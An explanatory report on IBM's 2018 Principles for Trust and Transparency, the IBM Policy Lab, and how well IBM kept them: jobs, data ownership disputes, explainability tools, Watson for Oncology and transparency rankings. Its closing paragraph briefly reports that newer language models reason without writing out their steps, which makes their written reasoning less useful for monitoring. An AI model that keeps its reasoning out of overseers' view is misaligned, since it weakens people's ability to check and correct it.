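# IBM's 2018 Principles for Trust and Transparency and the IBM Policy Lab

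## What IBM published in 2018 and how the Policy Lab followed

In May 2018, the American computing company IBM published its Principles for Trust and Transparency, three commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) and data. IBM stated that the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence, that "data and insights belong to their creator", and that any new technology, including AI, must be transparent and explainable. Roughly, the second principle means that IBM's clients keep their own data and insights, and the third means that people should be able to find out where an AI system is in use and why it gave the answer it did. IBM offered the principles to other technology companies as "a roadmap".

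Twenty months later, in January 2020, IBM formally launched the IBM Policy Lab, an in-house forum that writes proposals for governments. The Lab cited the 2018 principles when it called for "precision regulation" of AI, IBM's name for rules that target particular uses of a technology and grow stricter with the risk. The principles therefore serve as both a promise to customers and a basis for lobbying. These roles are hard to separate because the 2018 text already contained a good deal of both.

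### The launch in Paris

Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, presented the principles on 24 May 2018 in a keynote at Viva Technology, a technology fair in Paris. The organisers had named them two days earlier in a press release, Viva Technology's *Ginni Rometty, Chairman, President and CEO of IBM* (2018), adding that the principles had guided IBM's work with clients "for decades". VentureBeat's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty calls on developers to embrace responsible AI principles* (2018), published the day of the keynote, confirms that Rometty went through all three on stage and urged other developers to adopt them. IBM's policy blog dates the full text 30 May, so IBM may have published it a few days after the speech.

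The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, took effect on 25 May, the day after the keynote, and reporters noticed the timing. Axios previewed the trip in *IBM bringing 1,800 AI jobs to France* (2018) and expected IBM to make a new commitment on data privacy and sharply criticize technology companies that could not protect their customers' data. Axios saw the visit as one of several moves by IBM to distance itself from peers facing the "techlash", the public backlash against large technology companies.

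IBM risked little by drawing that contrast, because it sold mainly to organisations. Some years before, it had written in *A letter to our clients about government access to data* that "IBM is fundamentally an enterprise company" and that it dealt mainly with business data. By 2018 it was telling audiences that 95 percent of Fortune 500 companies trusted it with their data.

Many of these clients wanted more control over their data. Stewart (2017), in *IBM hands greater data controls to clients ahead of looming GDPR deadline*, reported that from December 2017 IBM would let only its own EU-based employees access client data in its main German cloud centre. In the accompanying statement, published in Compare the Cloud's *IBM Underscores Commitment to Data Responsibility*, an IBM executive wrote that he or she heard "every day" from clients who needed tighter control over where their data was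 stored. This is a seller's account of demand, but it is consistent with the approaching GDPR deadline and helps explain why one of the three principles concerns data ownership.

### Three versions of the text

The 2018 principles followed an earlier set, which Rometty announced at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 17 January 2017. IBM's *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era* set out the 2017 principles under the headings purpose, transparency and skills. "Cognitive" was IBM's word at the time for AI systems such as its Watson line. IBM changed the wording of its principles again in 2026.

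| | 2017 | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the technology | "to augment human intelligence", with systems remaining "within human control" | "to augment – not replace – human intelligence" | "to augment human capabilities" |
| Data | No separate principle; one point under transparency on clients' business models and intellectual property | "Data and insights belong to their creator" | "based on responsible data governance" |
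| Openness | Disclosure of where IBM applies AI, the main data sources and the training methods | The same disclosures, plus explainability and a duty to address bias | "open and transparent" |
| Skills | A separate principle | A set of points under augmentation | No separate principle |

Most of the changes IBM made between 2017 and 2018 were to which ideas counted as principles. Skills had been a principle and became supporting material for augmentation. IBM made client ownership, previously a point under transparency, a principle and broadened it. The 2017 point covered business models and intellectual property, and the 2018 principle extended to client data and the insights that IBM's AI produces from it. IBM also kept the old point under transparency almost word for word, so ownership appears twice in the 2018 text.

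The points about explainability and bias were new. IBM wrote that any AI helping with important decisions "must be explainable", and that bias "can never be fully eliminated" but companies have an obligation to address it. The words "not replace" were also new to the written principles, though Rometty had already expressed the idea in Davos, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty lays out guidelines for ethical AI development* (2017).

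In 2018 IBM also dropped the 2017 principles' forecast that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", and their commitment that the processes containing those systems "will and should remain within human control". Dropping the commitment matters more, since no company could guarantee the forecast. Rometty had told the Davos audience that people could always "pull the plug", but nothing on the 2018 page requires that anyone be able to stop or override a system.

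For about eight years after that, IBM made only light edits. A later edition of the page mentions watsonx, the company's newer AI platform, and changes "creator" to "creators". It also omits the 2018 commitments on encryption and repeats two bullets on client agreements and security practices in their place, which looks like an editing error rather than a change of policy. IBM's letter to clients still assures them that the company puts no "backdoors" (hidden means of access) in its products.

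The larger change came around June 2026. A copy of the principles page from 30 May 2026 still has the old wording. By 22 June IBM had published a page called "IBM's Approach to Responsible Technology", with the third set of principles, and by October IBM's policy site showed the same text at a web address similar to the old page's. IBM therefore seems to have replaced the 2018 page rather than kept it beside the new one. *What is responsible AI?* (Stryker, 2024), IBM's own explainer, still includes sentences copied word for word from the 2018 text alongside the new framework, including the demand that companies be clear about who trains their AI systems.

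The new wording is broader and softer. It refers to "technology", which lets IBM apply it to quantum computing as well as AI, and the "must" of the third principle is now "should". The data principle asks for "responsible collection, sharing, and use of data" and no longer assigns ownership. IBM has also removed the phrase "not replace" and moved explainability from the principles to a second tier called "pillars of trustworthy AI", where systems should "provide explanations and sufficient observability".

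The 2026 page goes further than its predecessor in two ways. One pillar covers consumers' privacy and data rights, whereas the 2018 privacy pledge concerned the data of IBM's clients. Under another pillar, users should receive notice when they are dealing with an AI system.

### Policy positions inside the principles

IBM addressed much of the 2018 page to governments. Under augmentation, it argued that taxing automation was no effective substitute for investing in the workforce, and it asked governments to align education with the skills employers want and to support retraining. Under data, it opposed any effort to weaken commercial encryption and backed trade agreements that limit data localisation laws, which require companies to keep data inside one country. It wanted governments to ask clients for their data before asking IBM, and it promised to challenge gag orders that would stop it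 from telling clients about such requests. It preferred "voluntary, industry best practices" for cybersecurity. IBM's two-page PDF version is much less political because it omits its positions on automation taxes and encryption.

These positions suited IBM's business. A company with data centres in many countries gains from free movement of data, and IBM hints at this on the page by mentioning its investment in cloud centres around the world alongside its case against localisation. The positions were consistent with the German arrangement of December 2017, because IBM was willing to sell clients local control over their data but objected when a government made it compulsory.

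The page did not propose an AI law. It came closest in expressing "firm support" for policies that would ensure people understand how an AI system reached a conclusion, but IBM attached no regulator, penalty or legal duty to this. Slides from the company's government affairs staff, IBM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), were blunter, following the three principles with a warning that "over-regulating AI through government intervention freezes innovation".

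The data passages are older than the AI passages around them. Many come from the letter to clients, which IBM's PDF links at an address dated March 2014. IBM wrote the letter after the disclosure of PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), and used it to deny having handed over client data under PRISM or any bulk collection. The 2018 principles repeat the letter's sentence about governments dealing directly with the client unchanged. Elsewhere IBM broadened the wording to cover all governments. The letter referred to the NSA, US national security orders and data stored outside the United States, while the 2018 page refers to "any government agency" and data outside a government's "lawful jurisdiction".

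Between publishing the letter and the principles, IBM ran a campaign called "data responsibility". The blog copy of the letter, *A Letter to Our Clients About Government Access to Data*, appears under that heading. Several pages of the 2018 slides still have the footer "Data Responsibility @ IBM / October 2017", though the page that shows the three principles does not. Someone probably added the principles to an existing deck, so the footer is not evidence that the principles existed in October 2017.

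Rometty returned to the theme in a January 2018 article for the World Economic Forum, calling for strong encryption and openness about data practices. At IBM's Think conference, TechTarget reported, she said companies would "all be judged not just by how we use data" but by whether they were data stewards. A polished version of that sentence appears on the 2018 page as a quotation from her.

IBM claimed that it had followed the principles for decades. The written record on its handling of client data goes back several years before 2018, but there is much less on explainability, a word that does not appear in the principles IBM announced sixteen months before the 2018 ones. Rometty made a more careful claim in her letter for IBM's 2017 corporate responsibility report, writing that the company had turned decades of experience into "a formal set of guidelines".

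### The IBM Policy Lab

IBM began using the Policy Lab name in late 2019. VentureBeat's *IBM unveils Policy Lab advocates precision regulation of AI* dates a soft launch to that November. An IBM event page, which still lists placeholder speakers from a template, advertises a Brussels launch on 13 December, presumably also in 2019.

IBM formally launched the Policy Lab in Davos on 22 January 2020, at a panel that Rometty hosted with the head of Siemens, a White House deputy chief of staff and the secretary-general of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The AI paper, *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI* (Hagemann and Leclerc, 2020), had come out the day before and cited the 2018 principles for the view that AI systems "need to be transparent and explainable".

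Ryan Hagemann in Washington and Jean-Marc Leclerc in Brussels co-directed the Lab. Hagemann came from think tanks, where he had written about autonomous vehicles, drones and "soft law", meaning expectations that are not legally enforced. Leclerc had a background in industry associations. When the Lab launched, he was vice-chair of the digital economy committee of the American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union and chaired a regional policy committee of the Software Alliance, a trade group.

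IBM (2020) described the Lab in its launch announcement as a "global forum" for "bold, actionable policy recommendations". IBM's *Policy Lab Launches in Davos* adds that the Lab would bring together thinkers from public policy, academia and technology. ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, which heard Hagemann speak, called it "an IBM internal think tank". That label seems more accurate, because IBM employees ran the Lab and its papers appeared on the company's policy site as IBM positions, next to those of the government affairs department.

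The launch was well timed because some form of AI law by then looked likely, at least in Europe, and IBM, which had warned against over-regulation in 2018, had reason to say which form it preferred. The new European Commission had indicated that it would legislate on AI within its first 100 days, the White House had just issued guidelines for regulating AI, and Google's chief executive had called for regulation the day before IBM's paper appeared.

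IBM also released a poll it had commissioned from the research firm Morning Consult, in which 62 percent of Americans and about 70 percent of Europeans favoured a "precision regulation approach" to technology. Fewer than 10 percent in either region supported "broad regulation". "Precision regulation" was IBM's own flattering label, so the result may reflect the wording as much as a considered view of policy.

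The Lab was active for at least four years, but it is doubtful that it still exists under that name. An older IBM policy home page, whose newest item dates from January 2024, has a subscription link for a fortnightly newsletter by the two co-directors, and a 2024 speaker biography, BBB National Programs' *Ryan Hagemann*, still calls Hagemann a co-director. By August 2026, IBM's main page for this work, *Government and Regulatory Affairs*, did not mention the Lab. It listed Leclerc as director of EU affairs and did not list Hagemann.

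That list is weak evidence about any one person, since it also omits Mike Harney, who leads the department according to The Conference Board's *Mike Harney*. IBM does not appear to have announced a closure, and most likely it let the name lapse and moved the work back into government affairs. It kept the slogan "precision regulation," writing in a retrospective on its AI Ethics Board, an internal body now called the Responsible Technology Board, that it had advocated such regulation since the board's inception in 2019.

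## AI should augment people, and clients own their data

### What "augment" commits IBM to

IBM's first principle combines three claims about AI that "augments" people. IBM aims to build tools that extend what people can do, people are responsible for the decisions, and AI "should make ALL of us better at our jobs", which is a forecast or at least a hope. IBM stated the design aim and the forecast explicitly in 2018 but left human responsibility mostly to inference, having dropped its 2017 commitment to human control. It spelled out that responsibility in later guidance.

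A tool can meet the design aim and the rule of responsibility and still lead to job losses. Suppose ten clerks at an insurer each decide 20 claims a day, and the insurer buys software that reads the files and drafts a recommendation. Each clerk can now decide 40. The software extends what the clerks can do, and a clerk still signs every decision. But if the insurer still receives 200 claims a day, it needs only five clerks. It will keep all ten only if claims double or it finds other work for the remaining five.

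The effect on jobs therefore depends largely on whether there is more work to do. TechRepublic's *3 guiding principles for ethical AI, from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty* (2017) reports that in Davos in 2017 Rometty pointed to Watson's cancer adviser in India, where she said there was one oncologist for 1,600 patients. This was a favourable case, because a tool that lets each of those oncologists treat more people threatens few of their jobs. A back office is different, because a company needs only a limited number of letters confirming that someone works there.

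Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive since 2020, seems comfortable with AI reducing the number of workers a customer needs. *IBM CEO Krishna* (Millward, 2026) reports his view that AI can raise productivity by 30 to 40 percent, and that customers want help doing the same or more work with fewer people. If the amount of work stayed fixed, that gain would let a customer manage with roughly 23 to 29 percent fewer staff. IBM's wording allows this, since it rules out replacing "human intelligence" but does not mention human workers.

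The columnist Rob Enderle took the principle to promise more. In Datamation's *IBM Adds to Asimov's 3 Laws of Robotics* (2018), published within two weeks of Rometty's keynote, he called it a "fourth law" of robotics. He argued that Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws stop robots from harming people but don't address mass unemployment, and that IBM had now done so. In Enderle's version, no AI "will be designed to replace humans", except to protect someone's life and safety or where no human is reasonably available.

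The 2018 text does not support this reading. IBM promised to invest in training and said that better preparation would give more people "an opportunity to benefit" from growth. It did not promise to protect anyone's job or ask its clients to do so, and it opposed taxes on automation. Enderle's law would not prevent mass unemployment either, because it governs how engineers design a machine and lets the employer decide how many people to keep. The insurer's software would comply with it. *The New Laws*, an essay published by Brooklyn Law School, like Enderle, favors tools that help professionals over machines that replace them, but it proposes to achieve this through law and public policy. That seems the more realistic way to protect employment.

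### IBM's own staff

IBM's own workforce is a useful test of this principle because IBM both builds the AI and decides the staffing. In May 2023, Krishna told Bloomberg that IBM would suspend or slow hiring in back-office functions such as human resources. Ford (2023), in *IBM’s CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work*, put the number of these roles at roughly 26,000, about a tenth of IBM's workforce. Krishna said he "could easily see 30% of that getting replaced by AI and automation" over five years.

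That comes to 7,800 jobs, which is a projection, not a count of layoffs. An IBM spokesperson said that part of any reduction would come from leaving vacancies unfilled. CRN's *IBM Explores AI, Automation To Replace Thousands Of Jobs* also quotes the company as saying that it had no "blanket hiring 'pause'" but was being "very selective" about jobs that do not directly touch clients or technology. IBM was disputing the word "pause" more than the claim that it was limiting hiring. But Krishna had used the word "replaced", which IBM's principle rules out.

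By May 2025, according to Krishna, IBM had replaced "the work of a couple hundred human resources workers" with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, and had hired more programmers and salespeople as a result. His remarks appear in Slashdot's *IBM CEO Says AI Has Replaced Hundreds of Workers*, which excerpts a Wall Street Journal report. Shibu (2025), in *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO*, reports that IBM's HR agent, AskHR, automates 94 percent of routine HR tasks.

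Shibu describes the change as layoffs. The Journal's wording does not necessarily mean layoffs, since a company can automate someone's work and then reassign that person or wait for them to leave. SHRM, the HR professionals' association, noted that IBM did not say when the reductions took place.

Krishna also said that IBM's total employment had gone up, and the published totals are consistent with this. IBM had about 260,000 employees in May 2023 and 270,300 according to its 2024 annual report. A couple of hundred jobs is far fewer than 7,800, but HR is only one part of the back office and the five years run until 2028.

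In November 2025 IBM announced another round of job cuts. It told Fortune (2025) that they would affect a "low single-digit percentage" of its staff worldwide and that new hiring would keep its US headcount roughly flat. One percent would have been about 2,700 people. The cuts are weak evidence about whether AI is replacing workers, because IBM presented them as a shift towards software and AI businesses and did not say which departments would lose people.

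The hiring news of 2026 has been better. In February Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's head of HR, said the company would triple entry-level hiring, including for software developers. IBM says the plan is for the United States. Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026) reported LaMoreaux's reason for redesigning the jobs, which was that AI could already do most of the entry-level jobs of a few years earlier. Under the new job descriptions, junior engineers do less routine coding and spend more time with customers, and junior HR staff step in when chatbots need help. Fore's *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs* (2026) gives no starting number, so it is hard to tell how many jobs this means.

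A more concrete figure, from November 2026, covers a different country, India. IBM had recruited 5,000 to 10,000 people there over the previous year, according to Yuliastuti (2026) in *IBM Kucurkan US$3 Miliar di India, Bidik Bisnis AI dan Kuantum*. The figure does not subtract people who left.

IBM can reasonably argue that AI changed the mix of its jobs without shrinking the company, at least up to the end of 2024. That is a weaker claim than "not replace". An HR employee whose work went to AskHR is probably not the person IBM then hired as a programmer, and the company's total headcount doesn't show what happened to that employee. IBM's 2026 wording, "enabling humans to take on more value-adding" tasks, fits its record better because it implies that technology will take over some of the other tasks.

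### Agents that act with little supervision

AI agents raise a further difficulty because they put pressure on human responsibility for decisions as well as on jobs. *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI*, which contains IBM's current definition of augmentation, requires that AI enhance human intelligence "rather than operating independently of, or replacing it". It also requires that people remain responsible for decisions even when an AI system supports them.

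Read strictly, this rules out much of what IBM sells and uses. When AskHR completes a routine request from start to finish, no person makes a decision that the software could support. The same is true of AskIT, an assistant that IBM says resolves 86 percent of routine computer problems. The best-practices page itself advertises watsonx Orchestrate, an IBM product for building agents and automating repetitive tasks.

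IBM could reply that people set up these systems, review their results, handle the exceptions and are accountable for the outcome. In its guidance, IBM asks for human oversight "across the AI lifecycle" but does not require approval of each action, which supports this looser reading. Under that reading, nearly any agent is acceptable if someone is accountable for it, so the words about operating independently exclude very little. IBM gives no threshold, such as which actions need a person's approval or how many agents one person may oversee. The Policy Lab later treated the degree of automation as one factor in a system's risk, which is probably better than a yes-or-no definition.

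This question already affects IBM's consultants. Mohamad Ali, who runs IBM Consulting, described a model of "human plus digital labor" to Millward (2026), in *IBM Consulting’s Mohamad Ali Details ‘Human Plus Digital Labor’ AI Model*. Ali said he could watch 600 projects in real time, and compared the view to seeing people and robots build a car. The comparison is awkward for a company that promises not to replace people, because robots took over much assembly-line work.

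Responsibility also requires people who can catch mistakes. IBM's guidance says that working with AI should leave people "upskilled—not deskilled". In a survey by IBM (2026), 60 percent of employees worried that AI was eroding their skills, and they named critical thinking most often. Of the HR heads, 71 percent considered the ability to supervise, validate and override AI the workforce's most essential skill, but only 29 percent of employees ranked judgment as important. The survey did not measure actual loss of skill, but if the worry is justified, a person could remain formally responsible for an agent's decisions while becoming less able to judge them.

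### Who counts as the creator

IBM's second principle is that "data and insights belong to their creator". IBM reasons that clients own the data they supply, so they also own whatever comes out when they run it through IBM's cloud or AI.

Letting clients own the insights drawn from their data is a larger step than letting them own the data itself, because insights depend on IBM's software as well as the client's records. IBM could have claimed a share of the insights and chose not to. This matters commercially because a bank or retailer may fear that a supplier will learn from its records and sell the lessons to a competitor. IBM says it will use client data only if the client agrees, and only for purposes that the contract describes.

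"Creator" is an odd word to use in the heading, because the commitments under it are all to "clients", who are often not the people who created the data.

A hospital might use IBM software to analyse its patient records and predict which patients are likely to be readmitted within a month. The patients provide the facts, the hospital's doctors and nurses record them, and IBM built the software that turns them into risk scores. Each has some claim to have created the result. Under IBM's principle, the records and the scores belong to the hospital because it is the client.

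This protects the hospital. IBM needs the hospital's agreement before using the records to improve another product, and it expects a government that wants the records to ask the hospital first.

The principle gives no rights to the patient, who is the data subject, the person the data describes. If the hospital lets IBM train a product on the records, IBM has kept its promise even if nobody asked the patients. The principle also doesn't entitle patients to see their risk scores, correct them or have them deleted. Any such rights have to come from laws like the GDPR or from the hospital's own rules. IBM does promise to comply with privacy law wherever it operates, but the law already requires that.

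This is defensible. The hospital has the relationship with the patient and most of the legal duties, and a supplier that made its own promises to patients might interfere. But that defence treats the principle as just a contract term between businesses, whereas IBM published it as a general statement about who owns data and recommended it to the whole industry.

IBM's other statements differ on who owns personal data. IBM wrote in its letter to clients that where it has access to individuals' communications inside a client's systems, "such information belongs to our clients". Rometty wrote in *We need a new era of data responsibility* that companies must be clear with customers when they "ask them to give up ownership of their data", which assumes that people own data about themselves to begin with. The principles, published four months later, contained nothing similar.

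### Flickr photographs and the Weather Channel app

Two disputes in 2019 concerned people who were not IBM's clients. That January, IBM researchers released Diversity in Faces, a set of annotations for nearly a million photographs of faces, intended to make face recognition fairer. Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity in Faces*, showed that existing collections were skewed. In one widely used set, 77 percent of the faces were male and 81 percent were lighter-skinned. The researchers took their images from a public collection of 100 million photographs that users had uploaded to Flickr, and described each face using ten coding schemes, including skin colour, facial proportions and estimated age.

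*Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (Price, 2019) reported that IBM did not obtain express consent from the photographers or the people in the pictures. IBM relied on Creative Commons licences, under which photographers allow others to reuse their work on certain conditions. These licences cover the photographer's copyright and do not show that the people pictured agreed to have their faces measured.

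Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reports that Jessamyn West, whose pictures IBM had used, objected to "mission creep", in which permission given for one purpose is used for another. IBM replied that it had limited the dataset to publicly available image annotations, restricted access to verified researchers, and let anyone opt out.

Opting out was hard. People had to email IBM with links to their photographs, but IBM did not publish the usernames of the accounts it had drawn on, and CBS News reported that it offered no tool for checking whether a photograph was included. People had to use a tool built by NBC News, which had broken the story. According to an article from Santa Clara University, deleted photographs also remained in copies that IBM had already shared.

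The photographers were the creators of the images, and many of their licences required credit. Harvey (2021), in *IBM Diversity in Faces*, found that IBM gave none, and argued that this could amount to thousands of licence violations or more. No court had ruled on that claim when Harvey wrote. The head of Creative Commons at the time had taken a more permissive view of such reuse, citing fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

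The people pictured had a stronger legal route in Illinois, where the Biometric Information Privacy Act requires consent before a company collects data such as face scans. Illinois residents sued IBM under the act in 2020, and a federal judge let six of their eight claims proceed, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*. The two sides later agreed to dismiss the case, Inside Privacy reports, so the court never decided whether IBM had broken the law. Amazon and Microsoft, which the residents also sued over the dataset, won their cases partly because others had collected the photographs and generated the face scans.

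The other dispute involved an app that IBM acquired when it bought the Weather Channel's digital business in 2015. In January 2019 the Los Angeles city attorney sued IBM and the subsidiary that ran the app. According to a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2020), the complaint alleged that the app asked for users' location to provide local forecasts, but that the company also used the data for advertising and shared it with hedge funds without properly telling users.

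The parties settled in August 2020. IBM and its subsidiary agreed to revise the app's disclosures and, for two years, to notify the city of any changes to them. The new text included a notice that users could type in a location instead of sharing their phone's, as MediaPost's *Weather Company Resolves Location Privacy Battle In Los Angeles* reported. IBM told The Verge that the company had "always been transparent" about location data and that the claims were "baseless". It separately donated about $1 million of equipment for tracing COVID-19 contacts. These terms improved what users were told but did not stop the company from using location data for advertising.

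The city's claims never reached a verdict, so the suit does not prove deception, but it shows that IBM's principle fell well short of covering all its business. According to TechTarget, Rometty had told IBM's Think conference that the company's business model was "not about distributing data or in fact monetizing it". That fairly described IBM's work for large organisations, but not a consumer app that used location data to sell advertising. The app's tens of millions of users were not clients in IBM's sense, and IBM had not promised them ownership of their data.

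Writers and artists whose work companies use to train AI are in a similar position. They are creators, but the 2018 principles mention intellectual property only when it belongs to clients. On its 2026 page, IBM calls for practices that "respect copyright or other intellectual property rights", and places this under privacy. IBM does not say there whether a company must ask or pay before training on someone's work, which is what authors and AI companies disagree about.

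## What transparent and explainable mean

IBM's third principle requires both transparency and explainability, which are easy to confuse. Transparency concerns the system as a whole (what it is for, who trained it and on what data), while explainability concerns why it produced a particular output.

Suppose two banks use software to decide on loans. The first publishes a full account of its system, including the supplier, the past loans in the training data and the error rates. But the system is a large neural network, and nobody at the bank can tell an applicant why it rejected her. The second bank publishes nothing about its system, not even that it uses software. But the software follows a short list of rules, and the rejection letter gives the true reason: the applicant's debts exceed 40 percent of her income. The first bank is transparent but can't explain its decisions, while the second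 explains its decisions but keeps its system secret. The second bank's applicant knows what to change, but a regulator can check whether the training data left out some group of borrowers only at the first bank.

Companies often promise transparency and explainability together. De Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, found that 18 of 19 AI companies with explicit principles mentioned transparency, explainability or something close to them, which he counted under one heading. He also warned that the words are ambiguous and could refer to how a system produced its predictions, which features mattered in a particular prediction, or what would have changed it. The Policy Lab later split IBM's principle into "Don't hide your AI" and "Explain your AI".

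### What IBM promised to disclose

On transparency, IBM wrote in the 2018 text that technology companies must be clear about who trains their systems, on what data, and "most importantly, what went into their algorithm's recommendations". IBM also wrote that it "will make clear" its own uses of AI, major sources of data and training methods, a commitment it carried over from 2017.

IBM's heading on explainability covers all new technology, but the text below it requires explanations only where AI helps with "important decisions", a term IBM did not define. The only listed commitment about how a system reached a conclusion is to support policies that would help people understand it. IBM did not expressly promise to explain any of its own systems' output.

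IBM also did not say whether its disclosures would go to the client, the client's staff or the public, so a hospital's purchasing department could receive documents that its doctors and patients never see. "Major sources" might mean the name of a partner hospital or a count of cases for each disease. IBM named nobody outside the company to check that its disclosures were accurate.

IBM acknowledged that it could never fully eliminate bias, and said it would keep testing its systems and looking for new data sets. The admission seems right, partly because fixing one problem can cause others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which gains in privacy reduced fairness. IBM's Diversity in Faces, an attempt to make face recognition fairer, led to a dispute about privacy. But IBM set no target for reducing bias and did not promise to publish its test results, so an outsider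 could not tell from the principle whether the work was succeeding.

### FactSheets and AI Explainability 360

IBM developed tools for both demands. A FactSheet is a document in which the supplier of an AI service records how it built and tested the service, typically covering the intended use, training data, test results and known limits. Dobrin and Montgomery, then IBM's chief AI officer and chief privacy officer, compared FactSheets to a nutrition label and wrote that they "make AI more explainable". "More transparent" would have been accurate, because a FactSheet could put the first bank's account of its system into a standard form, but the rejected applicant would still not know why the bank turned her down.

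In 2019, IBM's research division released AI Explainability 360, an open-source collection of software for explaining AI models. Some of its methods build models simple enough for a person to read, while others explain existing opaque models.

One method of the first kind produces Boolean decision rules. For a loan model, it works roughly as follows:

1. The software turns the data into yes-or-no conditions, such as "debts above 40 percent of income" or "missed a payment in the past year".
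2. It joins conditions with "and" to form clauses. The finished model will be a few clauses joined with "or", and it will predict default if any one of them is true.
3. With 50 conditions there are about a million billion possible clauses, too many to try. The software therefore starts with a small set and works out which combination makes the fewest errors, while penalising or limiting the length of the rules.
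4. It searches for a new clause that would improve the result, adds it and solves the problem again. It stops when it finds no further improvement or runs out of time, and then settles on the final clauses.

The result might be "predict default if debts exceed 40 percent of income and the applicant missed a payment, or if the credit history is under a year and the loan is over $20,000". The model and its explanation are the same thing, so the explanation can't misdescribe the model. But a few short rules may be less accurate than a larger model, and they can't be used to write a letter or summarise a contract.

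The contrastive explanations method is of the second kind. It takes a finished model and one decision, such as a rejection, and searches for the smallest change to the application that would turn it into an approval. The search balances flipping the decision against keeping the change small, limiting it to a few features, and keeping the application realistic. A second search looks for the smallest part of the original application that is enough to produce the rejection. The applicant might learn that the bank would have approved her if her debts had been 35 percent of her income, and that her debts and one missed payment were enough for the rejection.

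This is useful to her, but it describes how the model responds to changes without explaining how it works internally. Several changes might have reversed the decision, and the software may report only one of them.

### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology, IBM's software for recommending cancer treatments to doctors, is a hard case for the transparency half of the principle. Two months after Rometty's keynote, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) described slides that the deputy health chief of IBM's Watson Health division presented in June and July 2017. According to the slides, IBM engineers and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, had trained the software on "synthetic" cases, meaning hypothetical patients. Each type of cancer had one or two doctors training the software,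 and between 106 cases (ovarian cancer) and 635 (lung cancer).

The slides gave an example of an unsafe recommendation. For a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding, the software had suggested a drug combination that included bevacizumab, whose label warns against giving it to patients with serious bleeding.

IBM had described the training differently. Its February 2017 product information referred to "thousands of historical cases". Around May 2018, the month of the keynote, the senior vice-president responsible for Watson said at an IBM event that the software had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". At an event in April he had called it "critical that everyone involved know what the data was that it was trained on".

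IBM called the report "not an accurate or timely representation", according to Morris's *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (2018). IBM said 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients, and that it had released 11 software updates in the past year. These figures suggest the product had changed since the slides, but they don't show how IBM had trained it. IBM continued to claim that it had trained the product on data from real patients, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

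Memorial Sloan Kettering explained in more detail that the developers first used historical cases, in 2014, and that IBM then found synthetic ones more suitable because old records do not always reflect the newest standards of care. The hospital had designed the synthetic cases to represent groups of its patients. It also believed that the bevacizumab recommendation came from system testing and never reached a real patient. STAT found no mention of harm to patients in the documents.

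The hospital's reason for using synthetic cases is plausible. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* quotes the hospital's lead Watson trainer, Mark Kris, who described updating the system as "a struggle" and recalled that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week. But IBM's principle concerned disclosure, and its public statements gave the wrong impression. A doctor would probably trust a recommendation less if she knew that it reflected the preferences of one or two specialists rather than thousands of patient records. IBM had already promised in January 2017 to disclose its main data sources and training methods, so it was not meeting its own standard.

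Better explanations of individual recommendations would not have solved this, since even a good explanation of why the software recommended one drug could leave out who trained it. A FactSheet might have solved it if IBM had filled it in honestly and had good tests to report. IBM had published studies showing that Watson often agreed with oncologists, but according to the slides, the company had designed them "in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". A FactSheet could have listed those results accurately and still misled its readers.

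### IBM's score for its language models

IBM has done much better on its large language models, which generate text. These are the main type of foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, gave IBM 95 points out of 100, the highest score in the index's three editions. The average was 40.69, and the two lowest companies, xAI and Midjourney, each scored 14.

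The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. They asked 23 companies to report on every indicator. Seven did so, including IBM, and the researchers compiled reports for another six from public information. Two team members scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89.4 percent of the time, and the companies could then respond before the scores became final.

IBM's entry was Granite 3.3, a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download. Of the indicators, 34 concern what went into building a model, such as data, computing power and labour. IBM must have earned all 34, because its total of 95 is exactly the sum of the highest scores in the index's three groups of indicators. The average score on these 34 indicators was 9.2. They cover the information that IBM had promised in 2018 and had given poorly for Watson for Oncology.

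The score measures how much IBM disclosed, not whether all of it is true. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher when they wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers, so effort strongly affects the score. IBM's business may have helped as well, since the top three companies all sell mainly to organisations. That can't be the whole reason, because another company declined to take part on the grounds that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. Like every other company, IBM missed the point for adequately disclosing how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. This omission is important, since a model may do well on a test partly because it has already seen the questions.

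The index has little bearing on explainability, because none of its 100 indicators measures whether a company can give the reasons for a particular output. The closest one covers whether users can see the "intermediate tokens", the text that some models generate before giving an answer. Stanford HAI reports that the standardised data needed to track progress on explainability does not exist, so there is no comparable score for that half of IBM's principle.

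### How far anyone can explain a language model

The intermediate text a model writes, which users can read as step-by-step reasoning, is becoming a less complete explanation. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model.

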